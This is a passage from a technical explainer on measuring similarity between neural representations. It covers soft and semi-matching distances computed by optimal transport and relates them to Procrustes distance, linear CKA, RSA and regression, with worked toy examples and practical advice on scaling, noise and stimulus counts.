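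The soft matching distance is therefore unaffected by reordering the units or duplicating every unit the same number of times, but it does depend on the proportions of the tuning curves. X and Z contain the same distinct tuning curves, yet their distance is 0.577 because x₁ makes up half of X and two thirds of Z. Making the layers wider doesn't remove this effect. If a layer of 96 units contains all the tuning curves of a layer of 64 uncorrelated units, half of them twice, the score is again 5/6.

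Ignoring uniform duplication makes sense when the number of units is an arbitrary result of measurement or design. If an experimenter records 100 cells in one animal and 300 in another, the difference reflects the recordings, not the animals. If the recordings sample cells at random, however, the proportions of different kinds of cell are informative about the brain area. Similarly, if one network is twice as wide as another and has twice as many units of every kind, it is reasonable to call their representations the same.

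Ignoring duplicate units makes less sense when redundancy is part of the question. If every unit has its own independent noise, averaging four copies of a unit cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so a downstream decoder can get more information from the larger population. The soft matching distance between the original population and one with four copies of each unit is still zero when computed from noiseless or averaged responses. Someone studying how far a network can shrink before it becomes fragile would want to report the number of units alongside the distance.

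The sensitivity to proportions can also be unwelcome. Electrodes may pick up large or active cells more easily than others, in which case the proportions in the recording partly reflect the equipment. Proportions are also irrelevant to some questions, such as whether a small network's features all occur somewhere in a large one. Soft matching still lowers the score heavily if the large network devotes many units to other features. If a layer of 256 uncorrelated units contains exact copies of all 64 units of a smaller layer, and the other 192 are new, the score is only 0.25, because the new units must be matched too. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing some weight to stay unmatched.

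### Sharing partners and leaving spares

Two simpler scores also handle unequal sizes, and both are closer to what this last researcher wants. The semi-matching score, which Khosla and Williams base on the analyses of Li and colleagues, gives every unit of X its best partner in Y and averages the correlations:

s_semi(X, Y) = (1/Nx) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ.

Several units of X may have the same partner in Y, and some units of Y may have none. Rectangular assignment is stricter because it gives every unit of X a different partner, so it only works when Y has at least as many units as X. Any extra units of Y stay unmatched.

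Khosla and Williams illustrate the weakness of both scores with three small networks. Call them F, G and H. F and G have three units each, and no unit of F has any overlap with a unit of G. H has six units, which are those of F and G put together. (The tuning curves have length one but are not centred. Centring curves that respond to separate ranges of stimuli would make their correlations slightly negative, and the example is neater with zeros.) Adding the toy populations X and Z gives this comparison:

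| From | To | Semi-matching | Rectangular assignment | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | H | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| H | F | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |
| X | Z | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Z | X | 1 | undefined | 0.83 |

Under semi-matching, F and G are both perfect matches for H, although they have nothing in common with each other. Sorting networks into families by this score could therefore put F and G together. Soft matching gives 0.5 for both comparisons with H, since each unit of F can send only half of its weight to the identical unit in H. The distances are 1 from F to H, 1 from G to H, and 1.414 from F to G, which satisfy the triangle inequality.

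The example is an extreme case of a general bias. Adding units to Y gives every unit of X more partners to choose from, so the semi-matching score from X to Y can rise but never fall. The same is true of rectangular assignment. A very wide layer will therefore look similar to almost anything compared with it. The soft matching score can fall when units are added, because each new unit takes up weight and must also be matched.

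Semi-matching from H to F also gives 0.5, so taking the lower of the two directions would fix this example. But it would still miss differences in proportions that soft matching detects. X and Z get a perfect semi-matching score in both directions because a unit can serve as a partner any number of times, so the proportions don't affect the score.

Semi-matching is still a good choice for one-directional questions, such as whether each feature has a counterpart among a network's units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained small networks to store up to 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units. They used semi-matching to check whether the features had clearer counterparts among the original units or among the outputs of a second network trained to separate the features. Unused outputs do no harm in this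 check, and forcing every output to match some feature would only obscure the result. For a general measure of similarity between two populations, the arguments for soft matching are stronger.

### Computing the plan

Finding the best transport plan is a linear programme with Nx × Ny unknowns. As in the one-to-one problem, some corner of the allowed region is optimal, and Peyré and Cuturi prove that a corner has at most Nx + Ny − 1 nonzero entries. A plan can be drawn as a diagram with a line between every two units that exchange weight. If some of the lines formed a closed loop, one could add a little weight to every other line in the loop and take the same amount from the rest, or do the opposite, without changing the row and column sums. The plan would then lie halfway between two other valid plans, so it couldn't be a corner. A corner's diagram therefore has no loops, and a diagram without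 loops always has fewer lines than points, which here are the Nx + Ny units.

This makes the matching sparse. For populations of 64 and 100 units, a plan has 6,400 entries, but at a corner at most 163 of them are nonzero. Each of the 100 units needs at least one partner, so at most 63 of them can have more than one. When the larger size is a multiple of the smaller one, there is always an optimal plan that splits none of the larger population's units. With 64 and 256 units, each of the 64 gets four partners in that plan.

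The usual solver is the network simplex algorithm, which moves from corner to corner and lowers the cost as it goes. Suppose it starts with a poor plan for X and Z, in which x₁ supplies all of z₃ and half of z₁, while x₂ supplies the other half of z₁ and all of z₂. This plan costs 5/3. The algorithm improves it as follows:

1. It gives every sender a collection charge and every receiver a delivery charge, so that the two charges add up to the shipping price on every route in use. If the charge for x₁ is 0, the others have to be 2 for x₂, 0 for z₁, 0 for z₂ and 2 for z₃.
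2. It looks for an unused route whose charges add up to more than its price. Shipping from x₂ to z₃ is free, but the charges come to 4, so this route is worth opening.
3. It shifts as much weight as possible onto the new route. Weight from x₂ replaces weight from x₁ at z₃, and x₁ sends that weight to z₁ instead, where it replaces weight from x₂. The exchange stops at 1/6, when x₂ has nothing left at z₁ to withdraw. Each unit of weight saves 4, so the cost falls by 4/6, to 1.

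A second round opens the route from x₁ to z₂ and produces the plan in the table for X and Z, with a cost of 1/3. The charges are now 0 for x₁, 2 for x₂, 0 for z₁ and z₂, and −2 for z₃. On every route, the charges at the two ends add up to no more than the route's price. When this holds, the weighted total of the charges is a lower bound on the cost of every plan. Here that total is (0 + 2)/2 + (0 + 0 − 2)/3 = 1/3, which equals the plan's cost, so the plan is optimal.

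For two populations of n units each, Khosla and Williams put the running time at O(n³ log n) with an efficient implementation, and refer to the Python Optimal Transport (POT) library. Doubling both populations makes the solver take a little over eight times as long. The POT guide gives the same figure for its exact solver and adds that memory grows with n². Two populations of 10,000 voxels need a cost table of 100 million entries, or 800 megabytes in double precision, and the transport plan can need as much again. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) recommends shortest-path algorithms as well as the network simplex for exact solutions. It also notes that a Julia library uses a version of the Jonker–Volgenant method, which also solves the one-to-one problem.

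For very large populations, an approximation called entropic regularisation is faster. It adds a reward for spreading the weight out, with a strength ε that the analyst chooses. Peyré and Cuturi show that the solution then has the form

Tᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ,

where Cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between xᵢ and yⱼ. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors uᵢ and vⱼ by rescaling the rows to their required sums, then the columns, and repeating until both are right. These steps are simple matrix operations that run well on graphics processors, and the guide to POT gives the running time as nearly O(n²).

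Entropic regularization blurs the plan. With a very large ε, the plan spreads each unit's weight equally over all units of the other population, so it no longer favors any particular match. As ε shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches an exact optimum, or the most evenly spread optimum if there are several. In the toy example, ε = 1 lowers the score between X and Z from 0.83 to 0.80. It also lowers the score between X and itself from 1 to 0.88, so the distance computed from that score is no longer zero for identical populations. With ε = 0.1, both errors are negligible, but smaller values slow the algorithm down. Khosla and Williams leave entropic versions of their distance to future work. For layers with a few thousand units, the exact solver is practical, so there is little reason to use an entropic version.

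## How do matching distances relate to Procrustes, CKA and linear regression?

Matching distances, the Procrustes distance, linear CKA and linear regression look like four unrelated methods, but they all start from the same table. For two populations X and Y with centred tuning curves, the table XᵀY has one row for each unit of X and one column for each unit of Y. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product xᵢᵀyⱼ, which is a correlation if the tuning curves have length one. These are the tables that compare the toy population X with Y and with Z:

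| | y₁ | y₂ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the measures come from choosing weights for the table's entries that make their weighted sum as large as possible. They differ in which weights they allow.

- One-to-one matching allows any permutation matrix, and soft matching allows any transport plan.
- The Procrustes distance allows any orthogonal matrix. Weights can then be negative, and a unit can have a nonzero weight with every unit of the other population.
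- Linear CKA allows any weights whose squares add up to 1. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, the maximum is then the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The best weights are proportional to the entries themselves.

Linear regression uses the table too, but first corrects it for correlations among the predicting units.

### The best rotation

The Procrustes distance between two populations of N units is

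d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all N × N matrices Q with QᵀQ = I.

There are infinitely many rotations, but the problem has an exact solution. Since Q doesn't change the norm of Y, expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Tr[XᵀYQ],

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one with the largest trace.

To find it, write the table as XᵀY = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are orthogonal matrices, and S has the singular values s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal, none of them negative, and zeros elsewhere. Moving U from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged, so

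Tr[USVᵀQ] = Tr[SVᵀQU] = Σₖ sₖRₖₖ, with R = VᵀQU.

R is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself. Its columns have length one, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that sum when R is the identity matrix, which means Q = VUᵀ. The sum of a matrix's singular values is its nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, so

d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

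For the toy populations X and Y, the table is a 45-degree rotation, so both singular values are 1. The squared distance is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

The last formula also works when the populations differ in size, because a rectangular table has singular values too. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show that it gives the same distance as padding the smaller population with silent units, and that this distance is still a metric. Silent units add rows or columns of zeros to the table, which add only zeros to its singular values. For X and Z the singular values are √2 and 1, and the distance is 0.414.

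### Squared entries and pairs of stimuli

Linear CKA adds up the squared entries of the table and rescales the total so that any population compared with itself gets 1:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The four squared entries for X and Y are each 0.5, so they sum to 2. The denominator is √2 × √2 = 2, so CKA is 1. For X and Z, the sum is 3 and the denominator is √2 × √5, so CKA is 0.949.

CKA doesn't capture tuning because it squares the correlations between units and adds them up. For example, x₁ correlates at 0.71 with y₁ and at −0.71 with y₂, and the squares add up to 1. A unit that correlates perfectly with one unit and not at all with the others would contribute the same amount. Matching counts only the correlations between the units it pairs, so two partial correlations can't make up for the lack of a perfect one.

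Kornblith and colleagues present CKA as a comparison of stimuli, which turns out to be the same calculation. The table XXᵀ, known as a kernel matrix or Gram matrix, holds the inner products between the population's responses to every two stimuli. The two kinds of table are linked by

‖XᵀY‖² = Tr[XXᵀYYᵀ].

The right-hand side multiplies the two kernel matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the kernel matrices when each is treated as a list of numbers. One can use whichever table is smaller. With 10,000 voxels and 1,000 photographs, the kernel matrix has a hundredth as many entries as the table of voxel pairs.

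The Procrustes distance also depends only on the kernel matrices. The squared singular values of XᵀY are the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX, which are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the product of the two kernel matrices. Harvey and colleagues use this to prove that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, a measure from quantum information theory that compares the kernel matrices directly, without any rotation. The matching distance can't be computed from the kernel matrices alone, because the toy populations X and Y have identical kernel matrices but a nonzero matching distance.

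CKA and Procrustes also weight the data differently. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal components of X, each scaled to length one, and λ₁, λ₂, … their variances. Let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same for Y. Then the numerator of CKA is

‖XᵀY‖² = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀvⱼ)².

Suppose two populations share a large component and a small one, and in both populations the large one has ten times the variance of the small one. The large component contributes a hundred times as much as the small one to CKA's numerator, but only ten times as much to the Procrustes formula, which adds singular values without squaring them.

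### Regression corrects for the predictor

Linear regression predicts each unit of X from a weighted sum of the units of Y, with no restriction on the weights. The least-squares weights are B = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX, and the share of X's variance that they explain is

R²(X from Y) = Tr[XᵀY(YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX] / ‖X‖².

Without the factor (YᵀY)⁻¹, the numerator would be the sum of squared entries again. The extra factor removes the predictor's own covariance. When Z predicts X, for example, both z₁ and z₂ correlate perfectly with x₁, and adding the squares would explain 200% of its variance. The correction counts the two copies as one predictor, so the answer is 100%. (Since two of the units in Z are identical, ZᵀZ has no ordinary inverse, and the formula needs a pseudoinverse.)

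R² is asymmetric because the formula removes the covariance of the predictor but not that of the target. So a larger population can predict a smaller one perfectly even when the reverse is impossible. For example, X predicts a population containing only x₁ with an R² of 1, but x₁ explains only half the variance of X.

Populations of the same size can give asymmetric results too. Let x₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which is uncorrelated with x₁ and x₂, and compare A = {10x₁, x₂} with B = {x₁, x₃}. The two populations share only x₁, which makes up 100/101 of the variance in A but half of the variance in B, so R² is 0.99 for predicting A from B and 0.5 for predicting B from A. A high regression score can therefore mean that the model captures everything in the brain area, or only its most variable component.

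The principal components make the relation to CKA explicit. Kornblith and colleagues show that regression uses the same squared overlaps between components:

R²(X from Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ(uᵢᵀvⱼ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ.

Regression weights each overlap by the target's variance, while CKA weights it by the variance in both populations. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the covariance within each population and so weights all overlaps equally.

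Neuroscientists usually penalize large weights and test the predictions on new stimuli. Both are necessary when the predicting units outnumber the stimuli, because unpenalized regression can then fit any target perfectly.

### Why matching distances are never smaller than Procrustes distances

Every permutation matrix P satisfies PᵀP = I, so every reordering of the units is also an orthogonal transformation. For populations of equal size, the two distances minimise the same quantity, but Procrustes has more transformations to choose from. A minimum can't rise when the set of candidates grows, so

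Procrustes distance ≤ one-to-one matching distance.

In the toy example, the Procrustes distance between X and Y is 0 and the matching distance is 1.082. The two distances can also be equal and nonzero. This happens if every unit in X correlates at 0.8 with its partner in Y and at 0 with all the other units, because the best rotation then aligns X and Y no better than the best reordering.

For populations of different sizes, a transport plan isn't an orthogonal matrix, so the inequality needs a different proof. It also requires dividing X by √Nx and Y by √Ny, because soft matching gives each population a total weight of 1 and the Procrustes distance doesn't. The following derivation is original to this section.

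1. Let T be any transport plan, and let a and b be two lists of numbers, with one entry for each unit of X and of Y respectively. Suppose the squares in each list add up to 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

   (Σᵢⱼ aᵢTᵢⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼaᵢ²)(Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼbⱼ²) = (1/Nx)(1/Ny).

The last step bounds the operator norm of T, which is the largest value that Σᵢⱼ aᵢTᵢⱼbⱼ can take. The Schur test bounds this norm using row and column sums. Each row of the plan sums to 1/Nx and each column sums to 1/Ny, so the norm is at most 1/√(NxNy).

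2. The singular value decomposition splits the table XᵀY into a sum of simple tables, sₖuₖvₖᵀ, where uₖ and vₖ now stand for the columns of U and V. Each of these columns has squares that add up to 1, so the first step applies to them:

   Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼxᵢᵀyⱼ = Σₖ sₖ(uₖᵀTvₖ) ≤ ‖XᵀY‖∗ / √(NxNy).

3. The squared soft matching distance is ‖X‖²/Nx + ‖Y‖²/Ny minus twice the largest possible value of the left-hand side in step 2. Replacing that value with its upper bound can only make the result smaller:

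   d_soft(X, Y)² ≥ ‖X‖²/Nx + ‖Y‖²/Ny − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ / √(NxNy).

   The right-hand side is the squared Procrustes distance between X/√Nx and Y/√Ny.

The soft matching distance is therefore never smaller than this scaled Procrustes distance. For tuning curves of length one, this also means the soft matching score can't exceed ‖XᵀY‖∗/√(NxNy), which we'll call the Procrustes similarity.

Optimal transport also helps explain the gap between the two distances. Harvey and colleagues note that the Bures distance, like the soft matching distance, is a 2-Wasserstein distance. It compares two zero-mean normal distributions whose covariances are the kernel matrices, rather than two clouds of tuning curves. After the rescaling, these covariances are XXᵀ/Nx and YYᵀ/Ny, the second moments of the two clouds. Scaled Procrustes is therefore the distance we get if we replace each cloud with a zero-mean normal distribution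 that has the same second moments. If two clouds have identical second moments but place their points differently, as X and Y do, the matching distance is positive even though scaled Procrustes is zero.

### Two rankings of the same populations

The table shows all four measures for the toy populations. The R² values hold in both directions.

| Pair | R² | Linear CKA | Scaled Procrustes distance | Soft matching distance | Soft matching score |
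|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.765 | 0.707 |
| X and Z | 1 | 0.949 | 0.170 | 0.577 | 0.833 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.949 | 0.170 | 1.028 | 0.471 |

Y is closer to X than Z is under CKA and Procrustes, but Z is closer under the matching measures. Each ranking is correct for the kind of similarity being measured. Regression doesn't distinguish any of the pairs.

Y and Z differ in both geometry and tuning. Their CKA value is the same as that for X and Z, because Y is a rotated copy of X and rotation does not change CKA. Their matching score is 0.471, well below the scores for the other two pairs.

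A researcher choosing a model of a brain area could face the same reversal. Y is the better model of X if the researcher wants one that represents the similarities between photographs as the brain does, but Z is better if the researcher wants one with units like those in the brain.

### RSA and CKA are nearly the same measure

RSA compares tables of dissimilarities between stimuli and CKA compares tables of inner products, a difference that Williams (2024) shows is largely superficial in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*. RSA was developed in neuroscience and CKA became popular in machine learning, and researchers often treat them as separate methods.

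The proof takes a few lines. If K is the kernel matrix, the squared Euclidean distance between the responses to stimuli i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Centring a table means adjusting its entries so that every row and column sums to zero. The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ is constant down each column, so centring removes both. Centring D therefore leaves −2 times the centred kernel matrix. Multiplying both populations' tables by −2 doesn't change the angle between them, so the cosine between the centred distance tables equals linear CKA.

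The equivalence requires squared Euclidean distances, centred dissimilarity tables and a cosine comparison. Most RSA studies violate at least one of these conditions. In the toy example, X has squared distances of 2 for A–B, 2 for C–D and 1 for the other four pairs of stimuli. In Z they are 4, 2 and 1.5. The cosine between the two lists is 0.965, and their Pearson correlation is 0.775. Centring the full tables first gives a cosine of 0.949, the same as CKA. A paper could report any of these three scores as "RSA".

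*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) illustrates the problem with not centring through an example in which two systems' responses to three stimuli have a CKA of 0 but an uncentred RSA score of about 1/3. This happens, for instance, when one system places stimulus 3 halfway between stimuli 1 and 2, while the other gives stimuli 1 and 2 the same response and stimulus 3 a different one. With three points in a plane, the uncentred score can't fall below 1/3. Distances are never negative, so two tables of distances always look somewhat alike. Williams leaves open whether analysts should always centre, but without centring, zero is not the right baseline for unrelated systems.

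The equivalence extends to nonlinear kernels. CKA with a Gaussian kernel corresponds to a centred version of RSA in which large distances level off at a maximum. The equivalence doesn't extend to RSA with rank correlations, which use only the order of the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that CKA also depends on their spacing, so two representations can order all their distances identically and still have a CKA below 1.

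*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives approximate formulas for networks that store features in superposition, meaning they have more features than units. In these formulas, linear CKA and RSA again reduce to the same cosine between Gram matrices.

### What a high score on one measure implies about another

A perfect score on a stricter measure implies a perfect score on the looser ones. If the soft matching distance is zero, the scaled Procrustes distance is also zero. Harvey and colleagues note that a Procrustes distance of zero means each distance between stimuli is the same in both populations. CKA is therefore 1. If CKA is 1, each population predicts the other perfectly by linear regression.

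The reverse implications don't hold, and for large populations the scores can differ greatly. Suppose X has N uncorrelated units and Y is a rotation of X that mixes all of them equally, so that every entry of XᵀY is ±1/√N. (Such rotations exist whenever N is a power of two.) CKA and R² are still 1, but the matching score can't exceed 1/√N, which is 0.71 for two units, as in the toy example, and 0.125 for 64.

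CKA can likewise be low even when regression is perfect. If we copy those 64 uncorrelated units and stretch the copy further and further along one direction, CKA falls towards 0.125 while R² remains 1 in both directions. Duplicating units has a similar effect, as in population Z. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that, in general, scaling and duplication change how much each direction contributes to CKA, so CKA can be below 1 even for representations that are exactly aligned in the paper's weaker sense.

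Scores just short of perfect are harder to translate. Harvey and colleagues prove that

CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ (Procrustes similarity)² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) × CKA,

where r_X and r_Y are the numbers of independent dimensions in the two populations. (Their version of the similarity divides by the norms of X and Y, which gives the same value when tuning curves have length one.) With dozens of dimensions, these limits exclude very little. Harvey and colleagues also find that the two similarities can differ by a factor of two or three, and conclude that researchers shouldn't expect them to be interchangeable.

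High-variance components are the main reason for such gaps. For example, two populations might share one component with a variance of 1, while each also has 63 components with a variance of 0.02 that correlate with nothing in the other population. More than half of each population's variance is unshared, and R² and the normalised Procrustes similarity are both 0.44. CKA is 0.98 because it squares the variances, which leaves the small components with almost no weight.

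Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, found the same effect with recordings from monkeys. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to the neural data, checking which components of the data it had acquired. When they maximised CKA on a simplified dataset with two components, the weaker one appeared only at very high scores, but it appeared much earlier when they used a Procrustes score. For one set of recordings, the noise reached a CKA close to 1 without encoding the task variables as well as the monkeys' neurons did.

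Cloos and colleagues also optimised two scores at once to find out which combinations are possible. On the dataset they tested, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not the reverse. They found no universal threshold for a good score. A Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good enough for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8.

CKA can also be much lower than the matching score. Suppose two populations of 1,000 units, X and Y, have 900 units in common, all uncorrelated with one another. The other 100 units of X are copies of a single tuning curve, and the other 100 units of Y are copies of a different one. These two curves are uncorrelated with each other and with the shared units. The matching score is 0.9 because nine tenths of the units have an identical unit in the other population. But the 100 copies form one large component in each population, and these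 two components are uncorrelated, so CKA is only 0.08.

A high matching score therefore guarantees a high Procrustes similarity, because of the inequality, but not a high CKA. It makes sense to report a matching score together with a measure of geometry, since neither can replace the other. (How well each measure separates known families of networks is a further, empirical question, and all of them depend on the sample: Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that CKA is biased when an experiment records only some of the neurons.)

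### Edge detectors, before and after a rotation

Khosla and Williams use the first layer of AlexNet to illustrate what rotation-invariant measures miss. In their version of the network, this layer has 64 filters, each a colour image of 11 × 11 pixels. Each filter's unit responds strongly to parts of a photograph that resemble the filter. After training on ImageNet, many of the filters look like edge detectors, with light and dark stripes at a particular angle. Similar filters appear in the first layers of many networks trained on natural images.

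Khosla and Williams then apply a random rotation to the set of 64 filters. Hardly any of the resulting mixtures still look like edge detectors.

Rotating a layer's weights has the same effect as rotating its responses before the nonlinearity. If each row of a matrix F contains the pixels of one image patch, and each column of W contains one filter, these responses are FW. Rotating the filters by a rotation matrix Q gives F(WQ), which equals (FW)Q. The rotation therefore preserves the distance between the responses to any two patches. CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent, while the soft matching distance distinguishes them.

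The picture is strong evidence that the units of this layer are not an arbitrary choice of axes. It is weaker evidence about deeper layers, where people can't judge the filters by eye and have to rely on a score.

The equivalence also holds only before AlexNet applies its rectifier (ReLU), which sets each unit's negative responses to zero. Rectifying the rotated responses generally gives a different result from rotating the rectified ones, so the two sets of filters would usually pass different geometries to the next layer. CKA measured after the rectifier could then distinguish the two sets.

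## How should a matching score be computed and calibrated?

The toy populations contain no noise, and all their tuning curves have length one. Real response matrices usually contain noise and tuning curves of different lengths, so an analyst has to make several choices before a matching score can be interpreted.

### Scaling the responses

Analysts usually first subtract each unit's mean response. They can then divide the whole response matrix by one number, which keeps the relative sizes of the units' responses, or scale each unit's tuning curve to length one. Khosla and Williams scale the whole matrix when they introduce the Procrustes distance, but scale each unit separately for the soft matching score.

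The two kinds of scaling can give very different results. Suppose two populations each have ten uncorrelated units, and one unit in each has ten times the standard deviation of the others. The two high-variance units have identical tuning, and no other units correlate across the populations. Each high-variance unit accounts for 100/109 of its population's variance, so whole-matrix scaling gives a similarity of 0.92, while per-unit scaling gives 0.10.

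There is a good argument for per-unit scaling in artificial networks. If a unit feeds into a rectifier, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so the size of its responses is partly arbitrary. The argument is weaker for recordings, because per-unit scaling gives a voxel that contains only noise as much weight as the most reliable one. If half the voxels are pure noise, the expected score on new stimuli is at most 0.5, however similar the other half are.

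A silent unit has no variance, so its correlation with any other unit is undefined, and analysts must remove it before scaling each unit. Longon and colleagues divided their stimuli into five parts and removed every output that stayed at zero throughout at least one part. Removing units that respond but are unreliable is a more consequential choice, because it changes which populations the score describes.

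Whole-matrix scaling can also distort the distance between populations of different sizes. For unit-length tuning curves x₁ and x₂, the populations {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂} have a soft matching distance of zero. Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm shortens the tuning curves to 0.71 in the smaller population and 0.5 in the larger one, which raises the distance to 0.21. Dividing by the root mean square length of the tuning curves instead keeps the distance at zero.

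*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* allows either squared Euclidean distance or correlation distance as the transport cost. The two can lead to different plans unless the tuning curves are centred and have unit length.

### What counts as a unit in a convolutional layer

Analysts can treat the channels of a convolutional layer as units and the positions as extra rows, or they can flatten the layer so that every combination of channel and position is a separate unit. A layer with 512 channels and 8 × 8 positions then has 32,768 units instead of 512, and solving the assignment can take 64³ (about 260,000) times as long.

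Flattening also means that a unit for the top left corner of the image may be matched with one for the bottom right. Scrambling the positions in one network only reorders its flattened units, so it doesn't change a flattened permutation measure. Williams and colleagues make this objection to flattened rotation-invariant measures, and illustrate it with images of handwritten digits.

Treating channels as units assumes that corresponding channels respond at the same position in both networks. Williams and colleagues tested this by trying every horizontal and vertical shift between two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In the three layers they examined, the best shifts were typically close to zero. When two layers differed in height and width, Williams and colleagues enlarged the smaller one by interpolation. Wu and colleagues avoid the assumption by averaging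 each channel over all positions, which discards the spatial pattern.

The extra rows are not independent stimuli, because neighbouring positions see overlapping parts of the same photograph. A thousand images with 64 positions each give 64,000 rows but much less information than 64,000 separate images would. An analyst who splits or shuffles the data should keep all the positions from one image together.

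### Matches that fit noise

The best plan is the one with the highest average correlation in the sample, and some of that correlation is luck. Take two populations of 1,000 units whose responses are pure noise. With M independent stimuli, the correlation between any two units is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√M. Each unit has 1,000 possible partners, and the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The expected semi-matching score is therefore about

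3.24/√M,

or 0.32 with 100 stimuli and 0.10 with 1,000. One-to-one scores are somewhat lower because two units can't share a partner.

The chance level depends only weakly on the number of units, since the constant rises from 2.51 for 100 units to 3.85 for 10,000. The number of stimuli matters much more. Quadrupling it halves the chance level.

The remedy is to find the plan on one set of stimuli and compute the correlations on another. If T is the plan from the training stimuli and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between xᵢ and yⱼ on the test stimuli, the held-out score is

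Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ.

For pure noise its expected value is zero, because a lucky pair on the training stimuli has no advantage on the test stimuli.

Held-out scores are biased too, but downward. Let s be the score that the two populations would have with unlimited stimuli. The plan fitted to a finite training set is usually not quite optimal, so the held-out score is on average at most s. The training score is on average at least s, because the plan fitted to the training stimuli scores at least as high on them as the plan that would be optimal with unlimited stimuli. (Sample correlations are also very slightly biased, but this hardly matters with hundreds of stimuli.) Reporting both scores therefore gives a rough bracket around s, and a wide gap between them means that the experiment used too few stimuli.

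Distances computed on held-out stimuli can violate the triangle inequality, so they are not guaranteed to form a metric. The proof of the inequality requires the transport plan to be optimal for the data used to compute the distance, and a plan fitted to other stimuli may not be.

Papers differ in how they split stimuli for fitting and scoring. Wu and colleagues report the mean of five-fold cross-validation for soft matching, Procrustes and linear predictivity. They divide the stimuli into five parts, fit on four and score on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been used for scoring. Longon and colleagues also report soft matching over five folds, and for semi-matching they choose partners on training stimuli and score them on held-out ones. Khosla and Williams describe a split for linear regression (70% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing) but none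 for soft matching. If they fitted and scored the soft matching plan on the same 1,000 photographs, chance alone could add around 0.1 to the scores of poorly matched voxels. The increase would vary across models and brain regions, because they differ in size and reliability.

### Two scores with the same name

A published "soft matching" score may be the average correlation of the matched pairs, as in Khosla and Williams and in Longon and colleagues. It may also be the correlation with mixtures weighted by the transport plan, which Wu and colleagues use. The second score was higher for the toy populations X and Z.

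The gap arises because averaging several partners cancels part of what they don't share. Suppose a unit has k equally weighted partners, each of which correlates at r with the unit and at ρ with the other partners. The average pairwise correlation is r. The correlation with the mixture is

r √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With four partners, r = 0.4 and ρ = 0.16, the pairwise average is 0.40 and the mixture scores 0.66. If the partners are identical to one another, ρ is 1 and the mixture has no advantage.

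The mixture score can therefore favour wide layers. An optimal plan between 1,000 voxels and a layer of 768 units has at most 1,767 nonzero entries, or fewer than two per voxel. With a layer of 4,096 units, there can be about five partners per voxel, and averaging over them removes more noise. Wu and colleagues average the two directions when they combine their measures, which makes the score symmetric but doesn't remove the benefit of averaging over more partners.

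The mixture score is a reasonable measure of how well one population predicts another under a strict constraint on the weights. The pairwise average is better for judging whether individual units have similar tuning.

### How many stimuli are enough?

A measure that allows more ways of aligning two populations can fit noise more easily, so it should need more stimuli. Williams and colleagues tested this on the final convolutional layer of two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the ratio of samples to units and compared measures that ignore permutations, measures that ignore rotations, and measures that ignore linear maps, the last with and without regularisation. The measures that allowed more alignments needed a higher ratio to stabilise. In a separate test, they compared a flattened rotation-invariant distance with the version that treats channels as units. The flattened distance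 was still increasing at 10,000 images, the entire test set.

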